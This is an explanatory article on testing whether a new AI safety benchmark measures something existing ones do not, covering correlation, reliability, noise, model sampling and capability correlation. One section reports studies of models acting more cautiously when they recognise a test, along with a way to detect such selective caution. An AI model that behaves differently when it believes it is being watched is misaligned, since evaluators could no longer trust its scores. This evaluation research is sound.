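# How to tell whether a new AI safety benchmark measures something existing benchmarks do not

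## What it means for a benchmark to add something

An AI safety benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers, used to measure whether the model behaves in ways that could cause harm. Many safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and the score is the percentage that the model refuses. Others test for bias, dishonesty or a tendency to leak private data. In BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, each item is a short scenario with a question. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes one in which a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model is asked which has had healthy habits recently. The scenario gives no grounds for choosing either, so a model that picks the slim patient is relying on a stereotype.

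Researchers have published hundreds of AI safety benchmarks. A new one is useful as a measurement only if its scores provide information about models that existing scores don't. Psychologists faced the same problem with questionnaires and aptitude tests in the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from them.

A benchmark's construct is the property it is meant to measure, such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Here, the attribute belongs to models instead of people, and it can't be observed directly. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation can be reported without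 further evidence, but a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more studies to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Similarly, a benchmark can show that a model refused 87% of its requests, but more evidence is needed to conclude that the model is good at refusing harmful requests.

### Correlation across models

Two benchmarks overlap to the extent that models which score high on one also score high on the other. Correlation measures this overlap. The table below shows five imaginary models' scores on three benchmarks of 100 items each, with each model's rank in brackets. The two refusal columns give the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. The scores in the last column ignore the models' answers and were set by tossing a coin for every item, with one point for heads.

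| Model | Existing refusal benchmark | New refusal benchmark | Coin-toss benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5th) | 40 (5th) | 51 (2nd) |
| B | 60 (4th) | 55 (3rd) | 47 (5th) |
| C | 70 (3rd) | 50 (4th) | 53 (1st) |
| D | 80 (2nd) | 65 (2nd) | 49 (4th) |
| E | 90 (1st) | 90 (1st) | 50 (3rd) |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 50 |

To correlate the two refusal benchmarks, we first subtract each benchmark's average from its scores. This gives −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for the existing benchmark and −20, −5, −10, 5 and 30 for the new one. We then multiply each model's two numbers and add the products: 400 + 50 + 0 + 50 + 600 = 1,100. Finally, we divide this total by the largest one that scores with this much spread could produce. To find that maximum, we square each benchmark's numbers and add them up (1,000 and 1,450), multiply the two sums and take the square root, which is about 1,204. The correlation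 is 1,100 / 1,204, or about 0.91. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

Model E alone accounts for 600 of the 1,100, so one unusual model can dominate the result. Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by using positions instead of scores. It squares the difference between each model's two positions and adds the squares. Only B and C change places, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. For *n* models, the rank correlation is 1 minus 6 times that sum divided by *n*(*n*² − 1), which here is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Ranks also suit benchmarks because a five-point difference on an easy benchmark is not equivalent to a five-point difference on a hard one.

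The new benchmark is harder, but neither number reflects this. Its average score is ten points lower, yet the models rank in almost the same order. Low scores from current models show that a new benchmark is difficult, but it may still distinguish between models in the same way existing benchmarks do.

Five models are also far too few for confidence in a correlation of 0.90. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders have a rank correlation of 0.90 or higher with the existing benchmark, so a random order would reach that level about one time in 24. The coin tosses in the table happen to correlate with the existing benchmark at exactly 0 by scores and −0.10 by ranks.

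### Where incremental validity comes from

In 1957 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser published a book on the use of psychological tests in personnel decisions. According to Hunsley and Meyer's *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, the suggestion that a new test for selecting staff should predict outcomes better than the best existing methods dates from this period.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out two kinds of evidence that a new test needs. Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs agree less. Until then, psychologists had mostly rejected tests for correlating too weakly with other measures of the same construct. Campbell and Fiske stressed that a test can also fail by correlating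 too strongly with tests of something else.

Their classic case was a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. They correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly with the corresponding part of an ordinary mental alertness test, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. Campbell and Fiske therefore saw no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate dimension. They added that a researcher can show that a trait differs from the traits it is compared with, but never that it differs from all others. They wrote that social poise is easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but that it should also be distinguished from leadership. Similarly, showing that a new honesty benchmark differs from a toxicity benchmark proves little if several honesty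 benchmarks already exist.

A test can meet both of these standards and still be of no use to someone making a decision. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed that an applied test should also have incremental validity, meaning that it improves prediction over easily available information. The outside outcome being predicted, such as job performance or a diagnosis, is called the criterion. As Hunsley and Meyer recount, Sechrest's minimum for comparison was a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview, and he also wanted a test to improve on simpler and cheaper tests. For an AI model, the easily available information would include its developer, release date and scores on general ability benchmarks, which often correlate closely with safety scores.

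Psychologists praised the idea more than they used it. When Howard Garb reviewed the clinical evidence in 1984, only 32 studies met his criteria, and many common measures had never been tested. Some results were disappointing; giving clinicians videotapes of an interview as well as the transcript, for instance, did not make their judgments more valid. In 2003, Hunsley and Meyer found that personnel selection had made the most progress, which they attributed to clearly defined outcomes, such as staff turnover, and to the money employers could save. They considered evidence of added information particularly important for a new scale in a questionnaire that already has several. Without it, they warned, psychologists could create an "almost endless proliferation of reconfigured items or variables".

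A new scale can overlap with an older one and still add something. Hunsley and Meyer describe how Scott Lilienfeld compared an older scale of psychopathic deviance with a newer scale of antisocial practices, both from the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire. Adding the newer scale to the older one improved prediction for most of his measures of psychopathy and antisocial behaviour, and adding the older scale to the newer one improved prediction for several of them. Lilienfeld concluded that the two scales shared much of their content but measured different facets of psychopathy.

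### Three meanings of "new"

An author who writes that a safety benchmark measures something new could mean any of three things:

- existing scores do not predict its scores;
- it measures a different construct;
- adding it improves the prediction of an outcome that matters.

These come apart, and evidence for one can be worthless as evidence for another.

A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have zero correlation with an existing refusal benchmark, yet it would measure nothing. Repeating the tosses would rank the models in a different order. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that would recur if someone repeated the measurement, and for the coin tosses it is zero. Real benchmarks are rarely this bad, but having few items or an erratic scorer adds random noise to the scores, which lowers their correlation with other benchmarks. A low correlation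 is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark measures something new until its author has shown that the scores are reliable.

Conversely, a benchmark can measure a different construct and still produce scores that existing benchmarks already predict. Suppose that the developers who train their models hardest to refuse harmful requests also train them hardest to be honest. A sound honesty benchmark could then rank models A to E exactly as the existing refusal benchmark does, and its scores would add nothing to a comparison of those five models. Honesty and refusal would still be different properties, and the rankings would differ if a developer trained for only one of them.

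A benchmark's scores sometimes reflect something other than what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, gives results more similar to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. An evaluator who adds BBQ accuracy to a set of reasoning tests to cover bias may therefore mostly be adding another test of reasoning. This matters because Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report in recent commercial releases.

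A benchmark can improve prediction of an outcome without measuring a different construct, although better prediction is probably the most demanding of the three standards in practice. Two bathroom scales whose readings each vary by a kilo give a better estimate of someone's weight together than either does alone, even though both measure weight. Similarly, suppose half of the variation in each of two refusal benchmarks' scores is noise, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. Either benchmark alone then correlates 0.71 with the models' true tendency to refuse, and the average of the two correlates 0.82. The second benchmark improves prediction by measuring the same tendency again. The two benchmarks correlate with each other at only 0.50, so a careless reader could think they measure different things. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) used simulations to show that, under conditions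 common in many areas of psychology, the usual regression methods for demonstrating that a construct adds something to related constructs give false positives extremely often, because those methods ignore measurement error.

A benchmark can also be reliable, clearly measure a different construct and produce scores that existing benchmarks don't predict, yet still not be useful. For example, a benchmark that measured how politely models word their refusals might meet all three conditions without improving forecasts of how often users will extract dangerous instructions after release. Whether this counts against the benchmark depends on what its authors claimed it would do.

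### What benchmark authors report

A comparison with existing benchmarks is easier to interpret when at least one of them is a trusted measure. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, the correlation alone does not show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. Psychologists can sometimes compare a new test with a well-validated older one. Desai and colleagues observe that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so the only comparison available for a new benchmark may itself be invalid.

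*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) suggests how little checking goes on. For this review, 29 experts read 445 articles introducing language model benchmarks, all from major machine learning and language processing conferences. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks stood out for targeting concepts without an agreed definition, such as harmlessness. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, though even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, it is hard to tell whether a benchmark disagrees with others for a good reason or because it is noisy.

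Bean and colleagues' reviewers recorded whether each paper compared its results with results on other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and a literature review alone did not qualify. They found such a comparison in 35.2% of papers. This is best read as a rough upper limit on the share that tested whether their benchmark added information, because a remark that models scored lower on the new benchmark than on an old one could be enough to qualify. The figure is also shaky, because in a subsample that two reviewers read independently, they agreed on this question 61% of the time, where guessing between yes and no would give 50%. They agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its target, so the 78.2% reported for that question deserves no more trust.

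Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks concerned with safety in a broad sense that includes bias and privacy. They found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know and specify in advance, 79% rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 38% tie their constructs or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Benchmarks with such similar targets and scoring could easily duplicate one another, but the review does not show how many do, because Yu and colleagues did not code whether benchmark developers had compared their scores with those from earlier benchmarks.

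Yu and colleagues' checklist for future authors includes an item on comparing their coverage with that of earlier benchmarks. They give full marks on this item to AIR 2024, a safety benchmark with risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The AIR 2024 paper maps three alternatives onto its own scheme and reports that the most comprehensive covers 71% of the categories at the scheme's third level. This is good evidence that the test items differ, but the scores may not. If models that refuse requests in the 71% refuse those in the other 29% just as readily, both benchmarks would rank the models alike.

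## Choosing the models, the comparison benchmarks and the scores

To find out whether AIR 2024 ranks models differently from the benchmarks it overlaps with, a researcher needs scores for the same models on all of them. Those scores go into a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Careless choices in building the matrix can produce a low correlation between benchmarks that measure the same thing, or a high correlation between benchmarks that measure different things.

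### Stating the claim

Developers should first write down what they claim is new about their benchmark, which models the claim covers, and which results would refute it. For a refusal benchmark, the claim might be that among chat models released in the past year, its scores correlate below 0.8 with those of every existing refusal benchmark, after correction for noise. Developers who wait until they know the correlation can present 0.7 as either agreement with earlier work or evidence of a new dimension.

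*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes inside companies, is a good example of fixing criteria early, although its developers wanted to show agreement rather than a difference. On 29 October 2026, before running the benchmark, they set the conditions for concluding that its ranking of models agreed with the ranking from a set of real company changes. The rank correlation had to be at least 0.6, its 95% interval had to lie above zero, and the correlation had to stay at 0.4 or higher when any one model was left out. With 12 models, the correlation was 0.92, the interval started at 0.50, and the lowest correlation after leaving out one model was 0.90. The developers added one check after seeing the benchmark results and marked it as a late addition.

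For a claim of novelty, the upper end of the interval matters more. If the threshold is 0.8 and the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the study shows neither that the benchmarks agree nor that they differ.

### Choosing the suite

The suite is the set of existing benchmarks that the new one must differ from. It should include the most similar existing benchmark and preferably at least one other benchmark of the same construct. If two existing refusal benchmarks correlate with each other at only 0.6, a new one that correlates at 0.6 with both is a typical refusal benchmark. The suite should also include general ability benchmarks.

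Desai and colleagues drew their 56 benchmarks mainly from SafetyPrompts, a review of safety datasets, and HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford. Seventeen test general abilities and 39 test safety. The team left out benchmarks that need human graders, lack a research licence or involve more than one exchange with the model. This kept the work affordable, but such a suite would contain nothing closely comparable to a new benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks.

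Some benchmarks need more than one score in the matrix. XSTest contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, so Desai and colleagues gave each model one score for refusing the harmful requests and another for answering the harmless ones. Averaging the two scores would give 50% both to a model that refuses everything and to one that refuses nothing.

### Collecting and cleaning the scores

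Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat the response matrix as the basic data of AI evaluation. It records how each model did on each item. With item-level answers, an author can estimate how noisy the scores are and spot failures that an average hides. Desai and colleagues found 52 items in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, where the correct answer is a two-step route, such as "west north", but the instructions tell the model to reply with a single word. 47 of their 53 models scored zero on every one of those items.

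They dropped bAbI and three other benchmarks because their rankings of models disagreed with HELM's published rankings. Only three models were available for this comparison. A random ordering of three models matches a given ranking one time in six, so a broken benchmark could still pass by chance.

Cleaning the data also shrinks the matrix. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. After they removed unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result, 5,067 remained. Of the 192 models, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks. For 35 of these, the scorer, which turns answers into scores, had failed on at least one item. That left 134 models for studying how the benchmarks relate to one another.

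The next step is to convert all scores so that a higher number means a safer model. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared format for evaluation results that includes a field for score direction. They note that 0.31 is a good score on a toxicity measure but a poor one on a coding test. An author who forgets to flip one benchmark's scores will see a correlation of 0.8 as −0.8.

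It isn't always obvious whether a higher or lower score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as biosecurity, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions that Desai and colleagues gave it. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so a low score can reflect ignorance or caution. Reversing scores so that higher always means safer also doesn't remove real conflicts between benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models credit for avoiding over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they look harmful), but these scores still correlated at about −0.7 with two refusal benchmarks.

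Finally, the author should drop benchmarks that no longer separate the models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They call it stagnated when the top models are tied but not close to that score, since better models may again get different scores. They found that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones.

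To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, *R*. Their index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. In the standard error, they replace the number of items with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 0.98 and the fifth-best 0.95 on a benchmark of 400 items. With 20 in place of 400, the standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02/20 + 0.95 × 0.05/20), or 0.058. *R* is then 0.52 and the index is 0.76, which they class as high. With the full 400, the standard error is 0.013 and the index is below 0.01, which falls in their lowest class.

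In their own sensitivity test, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class after this change, although their order barely changed (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether to drop one. Desai and colleagues used a simpler rule, dropping any benchmark on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. This removed four of the 56.

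### How noise can look like novelty

For example, we can roughly estimate the reliability of a 200-item benchmark on which models pass about 80% of items. With a different 200 items of the same kind, each model's score would change a little by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 0.028. A model's true score is its average over many such sets. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across models, their variance is 0.0025. The error variance is 0.0008, so reliability is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0008), or about 0.76.

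Doubling the benchmark to 400 items raises reliability to 0.86. Testing models whose true scores are closer together lowers it. If the standard deviation of the true scores were 0.02, the reliability of the same 200 items would be only 0.33. Truong and Koyejo stress that reliability depends on how spread out the models are as well as on the test, so an author can't just copy the figure from another paper.

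This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because all the models answer the same items and an unusually easy set raises every model's score without changing their order. With item-level answers, an author can split the items at random into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the results. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the extra noise in the shorter halves by turning a correlation *r* between them into 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.61 implies a reliability of 0.76 for the full benchmark. Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used coefficient, averages over all possible splits.

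Splitting items doesn't reveal noise from other sources, such as prompt wording or the choice of scorer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) surveys ten benchmarks, none of which separated out the variation due to prompts or temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Some tasks also have several legitimate answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if the scorer accepts only one of these, picked at random, the scores from two independent runs must correlate below 1. An author should therefore rerun at least some models with reworded prompts.

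Noise lowers correlations by a predictable amount, an effect called attenuation. If the noise in two benchmarks is unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the true correlation is 0.95 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the expected observed correlation is 0.95 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.71. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of scores that the other explains. An author who took 0.71 at face value would conclude that about half of the variation in the new scores was unexplained, but the figure for the true scores is about 10%.

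Dividing the observed correlation by √0.56 corrects for noise in the scores, but only if the reliabilities are right. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.7 would have given a corrected correlation of 1.10, which is impossible. If a scorer errs in the same way on both benchmarks, the noise is related and the observed correlation may be too high. It is safest to report both the raw and corrected correlations, along with the reliabilities.

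### How many models, and which ones

Even with perfectly reliable scores, a correlation calculated from a few models is an imprecise estimate of the correlation across models in general. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. For an observed correlation of 0.6, we calculate ½ ln(1.6/0.4) = 0.693, add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and convert both results back to correlations with the hyperbolic tangent.

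| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 13 | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 134 | 0.48 to 0.70 |

Thirteen models are too few to distinguish a near-duplicate of an existing benchmark from a benchmark almost unrelated to it, but small samples are common. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assessed 15 ability benchmarks using 11 models from four families. Truong and Koyejo recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations for finding faulty items, and that seems a sensible target for comparing benchmarks too.

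#### Related models

The intervals in the table assume that the models are independent, but models in one family usually share training data and methods. If all models in a family answered identically, 134 models from 13 families would provide no more information than 13 models, and the interval would widen to 0.07–0.87. Real families fall between full independence and identical answers.

A cluster bootstrap allows for this. An ordinary bootstrap draws models at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the correlation for thousands of resamples. A cluster bootstrap draws whole families instead. Desai and colleagues' 53 models belong to 31 families, so each resample consists of 31 draws. If a family is drawn twice, all its models count twice, and if it is never drawn, none are included. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations forms the interval.

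The result depends on what counts as a family. Desai and colleagues treat Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 as separate families, though Alibaba made all three. Their models come from only 15 developers, and resampling developers instead of families would probably give wider intervals. The method also fails when there are very few families. The four families in Qian and colleagues' sample allow only 35 different resamples.

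#### The range of models

Correlations shrink when the models are too alike, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at *r* = 0.8 across a broad sample, and an author keeps only models whose scores on one of them have *k* = 0.4 times the original spread. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation falls to *kr*/√(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²), or about 0.47, even though neither benchmark has changed. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI service prices, reports a real case in which accuracy on a benchmark correlated at only 0.21 with estimated capability within a narrow band of ability.

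This is a particular problem for claims about the best models. In the same study, all five benchmarks with usable item-level data were least informative about the models at the top of their range. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of recent models that both got at least 171 of 180 items right and differed by a single answer. If a benchmark reorders such models, the change may reflect little more than chance.

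Mixing very different models causes the opposite error. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated among small models and among large ones, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. If large models score 20 points higher on both benchmarks and make up half the sample, the overall correlation is 0.5. Combining old and new models can have the same effect.

The remedy is to calculate correlations within groups of models as well as overall. Desai and colleagues split their sample into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth was in the same direction, but its interval included zero with half the models. The right range of models depends on the claim. An author who says a benchmark helps to choose among leading models has to show that it is reliable and distinctive among those models,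 even if it is so across a broad sample.

#### Models that recognise a test

Some models may behave more safely when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, warns that benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds". The size of the effect is uncertain, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment it cites, reasoning models behaved much the same when they were made to state that they were being tested. In another, further training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though they never mentioned a test.

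If recognising a test raised every model's score equally, correlations between benchmarks wouldn't change. But if only some models become more cautious, two easily recognised benchmarks will share the distortion and correlate more than they should. A new benchmark that resembles ordinary use might then disagree with both. The disagreement would be useful to know about, but it would reflect which models recognise tests rather than the construct the benchmark is named after.

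Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to find such models. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on selected ones. They then looked for improbable patterns in the results, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of the runs with selective caution, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. A model that becomes more cautious on every item is harder to catch this way, and comparing it with its own earlier results works better. The models were following instructions, so the method may do worse on models that change their behaviour unprompted.

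### Reusing public data

An author doesn't have to run every benchmark in the suite. Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips to produce. They suggest running only the new benchmark on some of the same models. Other public sources of scores include HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard, Truong and Koyejo's torch_measure collection and Batzner and colleagues' shared repository. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses BenchPress, which compiles scores from papers and developers' model documentation.

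| Collection | Date | Models | Benchmarks | Item-level answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 2026 | 53 | 56 | Yes |
| HELM | From 2022 | 142 | 51 | Yes |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2024 | 4,576 | 6 | Yes |
| torch_measure | 2025 | Varies | 84 | For 69 benchmarks |
| Every Eval Ever | May 2026 | 22,235 | 2,273 | Optional |
| BenchPress | 2026 | 83 | 49 | No |

Desai and colleagues' data are the best starting point for most safety benchmarks, since the Open LLM Leaderboard covers only general abilities. But the newest Claude model in the data dates from September 2025, so an author making claims about the latest models will have to run the older benchmarks on those models too. torch_measure has little safety data. It includes answers from 18 models on JailbreakBench, 15 on BeaverTails and only 7 on BBQ. For HarmBench, WMDP, SafetyBench and DecodingTrust, it has the questions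 but no model answers.

The larger collections are mostly empty. Every Eval Ever held a little over 200,000 results in May 2026, while a full table of its models and benchmarks would have about 50 million cells. BenchPress is 33.8% full. If its gaps were random, two benchmarks would share only nine or ten models on average, too few to estimate their correlation reliably. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* accordingly treats these correlations as poorly estimated. *The Price of Intelligence* is stricter and disregards any pair of benchmarks that share fewer than 20 models. The only negative correlation between benchmarks in that study was based on 11 shared models. Gaps are also rarely random, because developers choose which scores to publish and old models are seldom tested on new benchmarks.

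Scores from different sources may not be comparable even when the model and benchmark have the same names. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with one piece of evaluation software and 48.8 with another. Before adding a new benchmark's scores to someone else's table, an author should rerun a few of the table's models on a benchmark already in it and check that the results match the existing scores.

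## Checking the benchmark against general capability

Once the score matrix is ready, the author should check how well models' general capability predicts their scores on the new benchmark. Capability scores exist for almost every model, often before anyone has run a safety benchmark on it.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out a large check of this kind. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks make it easy to present improvements in capability as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

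### Calculating a capability score

Ren and colleagues used 26 open chat models, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run every model on a set of ability benchmarks. They used 12: LogiQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA, ARC Challenge and BBH for reasoning and common sense, MMLU and MedQA for knowledge, MATH and GSM8K for mathematics, and LAMBADA for predicting the last word of a passage.
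2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average across the models and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, benchmarks with widely spread scores would count for more.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of 12 weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the weighted total of the scores vary as much as possible across models.
4. Calculate each model's weighted total. This is its capability score.
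5. Convert the safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculate its Spearman correlation with the capability scores. This is its capability correlation.

The third step is easiest to picture with two ability benchmarks. If we plot each model's scores with one benchmark on each axis, the points form a long cloud, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. For two standardised benchmarks with a positive correlation, this direction is always the diagonal, and both weights are 0.71. A model with standardised scores of 1.2 and 0.8 then has a capability score of about 1.4. With more than two benchmarks, those that correlate most strongly with the rest get the largest weights.

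adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the study on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 asked why they hadn't just averaged the ability scores. adamk replied that averaging would probably lead to very similar conclusions. This seems right. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 0.289, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score 12 × 0.289, or 3.46. The top model in the study, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, scored 4.85, so it was about 1.4 standard deviations above average on a typical benchmark. The bottom model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, scored −7.56.

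The capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, about what their correlations with one another imply. If every pair correlates at *r*, the first principal component captures (1 + 11*r*)/12 of the variance. The average correlation between pairs was 0.675, which gives 70%, compared with 8% for uncorrelated benchmarks.

Anyone repeating the procedure on current models will need harder capability benchmarks, because GPT-4o scored 100% on COPA and 95.8% on PIQA when Ren and colleagues tested it in 2024.

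### Results for models from 2024 and earlier

As a guide to what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, and the average of 0.675 between their own ability benchmarks. They treat anything below 0.40 as low. Their paper gives correlations as percentages, so the 0.82 for ETHICS in this table appears there as 82.2%.

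| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Inference questions written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversations | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and misleading rewording | 0.66 |
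| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, computer-generated suffixes | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| HarmBench, human-written prompts | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| HarmBench, prompts refined by another model | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
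| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biological | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

GPQA and QuALITY appear among safety benchmarks because researchers use both in experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose answers people can't easily check.

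Around half of the safety benchmarks had high capability correlations. The 0.675 average is a slightly misleading standard for judging them because it is an average of correlations between pairs of individual benchmarks, while the capability score combines 12 benchmarks and therefore contains less noise. If a thirteenth capability benchmark correlated at 0.675 with each of those 12, its correlation with their total would be 12 × 0.675/√(12 + 132 × 0.675), or about 0.81. ETHICS, ANLI, MT-Bench and GPQA are all close to 0.81, so they follow the capability score about as closely as another capability benchmark would. Chatbot Arena follows it less closely, at 0.62.

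ANLI, AdvGLUE and the jailbreak tests are all meant to measure robustness to adversarial inputs, but their correlations with general capability run from 0.82 to −0.43. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments about what a benchmark should measure are a poor guide and that authors have to calculate the correlation. For example, AdvGLUE adds adversarial changes to tasks from an older benchmark, GLUE. The original tasks had a capability correlation of 0.62, so the changes did not separate the benchmark from general ability.

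An overall correlation can also hide differences between the parts of a benchmark. The deontology questions in ETHICS, which are about duties and exemptions from them, had a capability correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.75 for the questions about utilitarianism. For HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented facts, the correlation ranged from 0.18 on question answering to 0.89 on dialogue. If a benchmark has several parts, its author should report a correlation for each one.

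All these figures are imprecise. Even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 would run from 0.01 to 0.68, or from almost no relation to nearly the average correlation between two ability benchmarks. The real uncertainty is larger because the models come from eight developers, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

The wide range of model sizes also raises the correlations. If we kept only models whose capability scores had 0.4 times the original spread, the correlation of 0.82 for ETHICS would fall to about 0.50, according to the formula for restriction of range. A benchmark that mostly reflects capability across all models could still distinguish between similarly capable leading models.

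### Results for newer models

Several studies have compared newer models' scores on safety and ability benchmarks, although none of those below repeated the procedure exactly. Desai and colleagues tested a set of models, about half of them released after October 2024. They found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with one another. The correlations with ability were negative for the privacy and unsafe behaviour group, which includes WMDP and a sycophancy test. These findings agree with the 2024 results on ethics, sycophancy and hazardous knowledge.

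Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks using models' answers to individual items. They applied item response theory, which uses an item's difficulty and a model's level on an underlying trait to predict whether the model will pass the item. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether giving each model a separate trait level for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than giving it one shared level. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass was given a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen fail. Separate trait levels raised AUC by 0.012 on average for pairs of ability benchmarks, and by the same amount when one of the pair was an ethics benchmark. For refusal paired with over-refusal, the gain was 0.062.

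This method sometimes gives a different result from the correlation between total scores. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlates at 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, but modeling the two with separate traits raised AUC by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal. An author who finds a high correlation with ability should look at the individual items before deciding that the benchmark is redundant.

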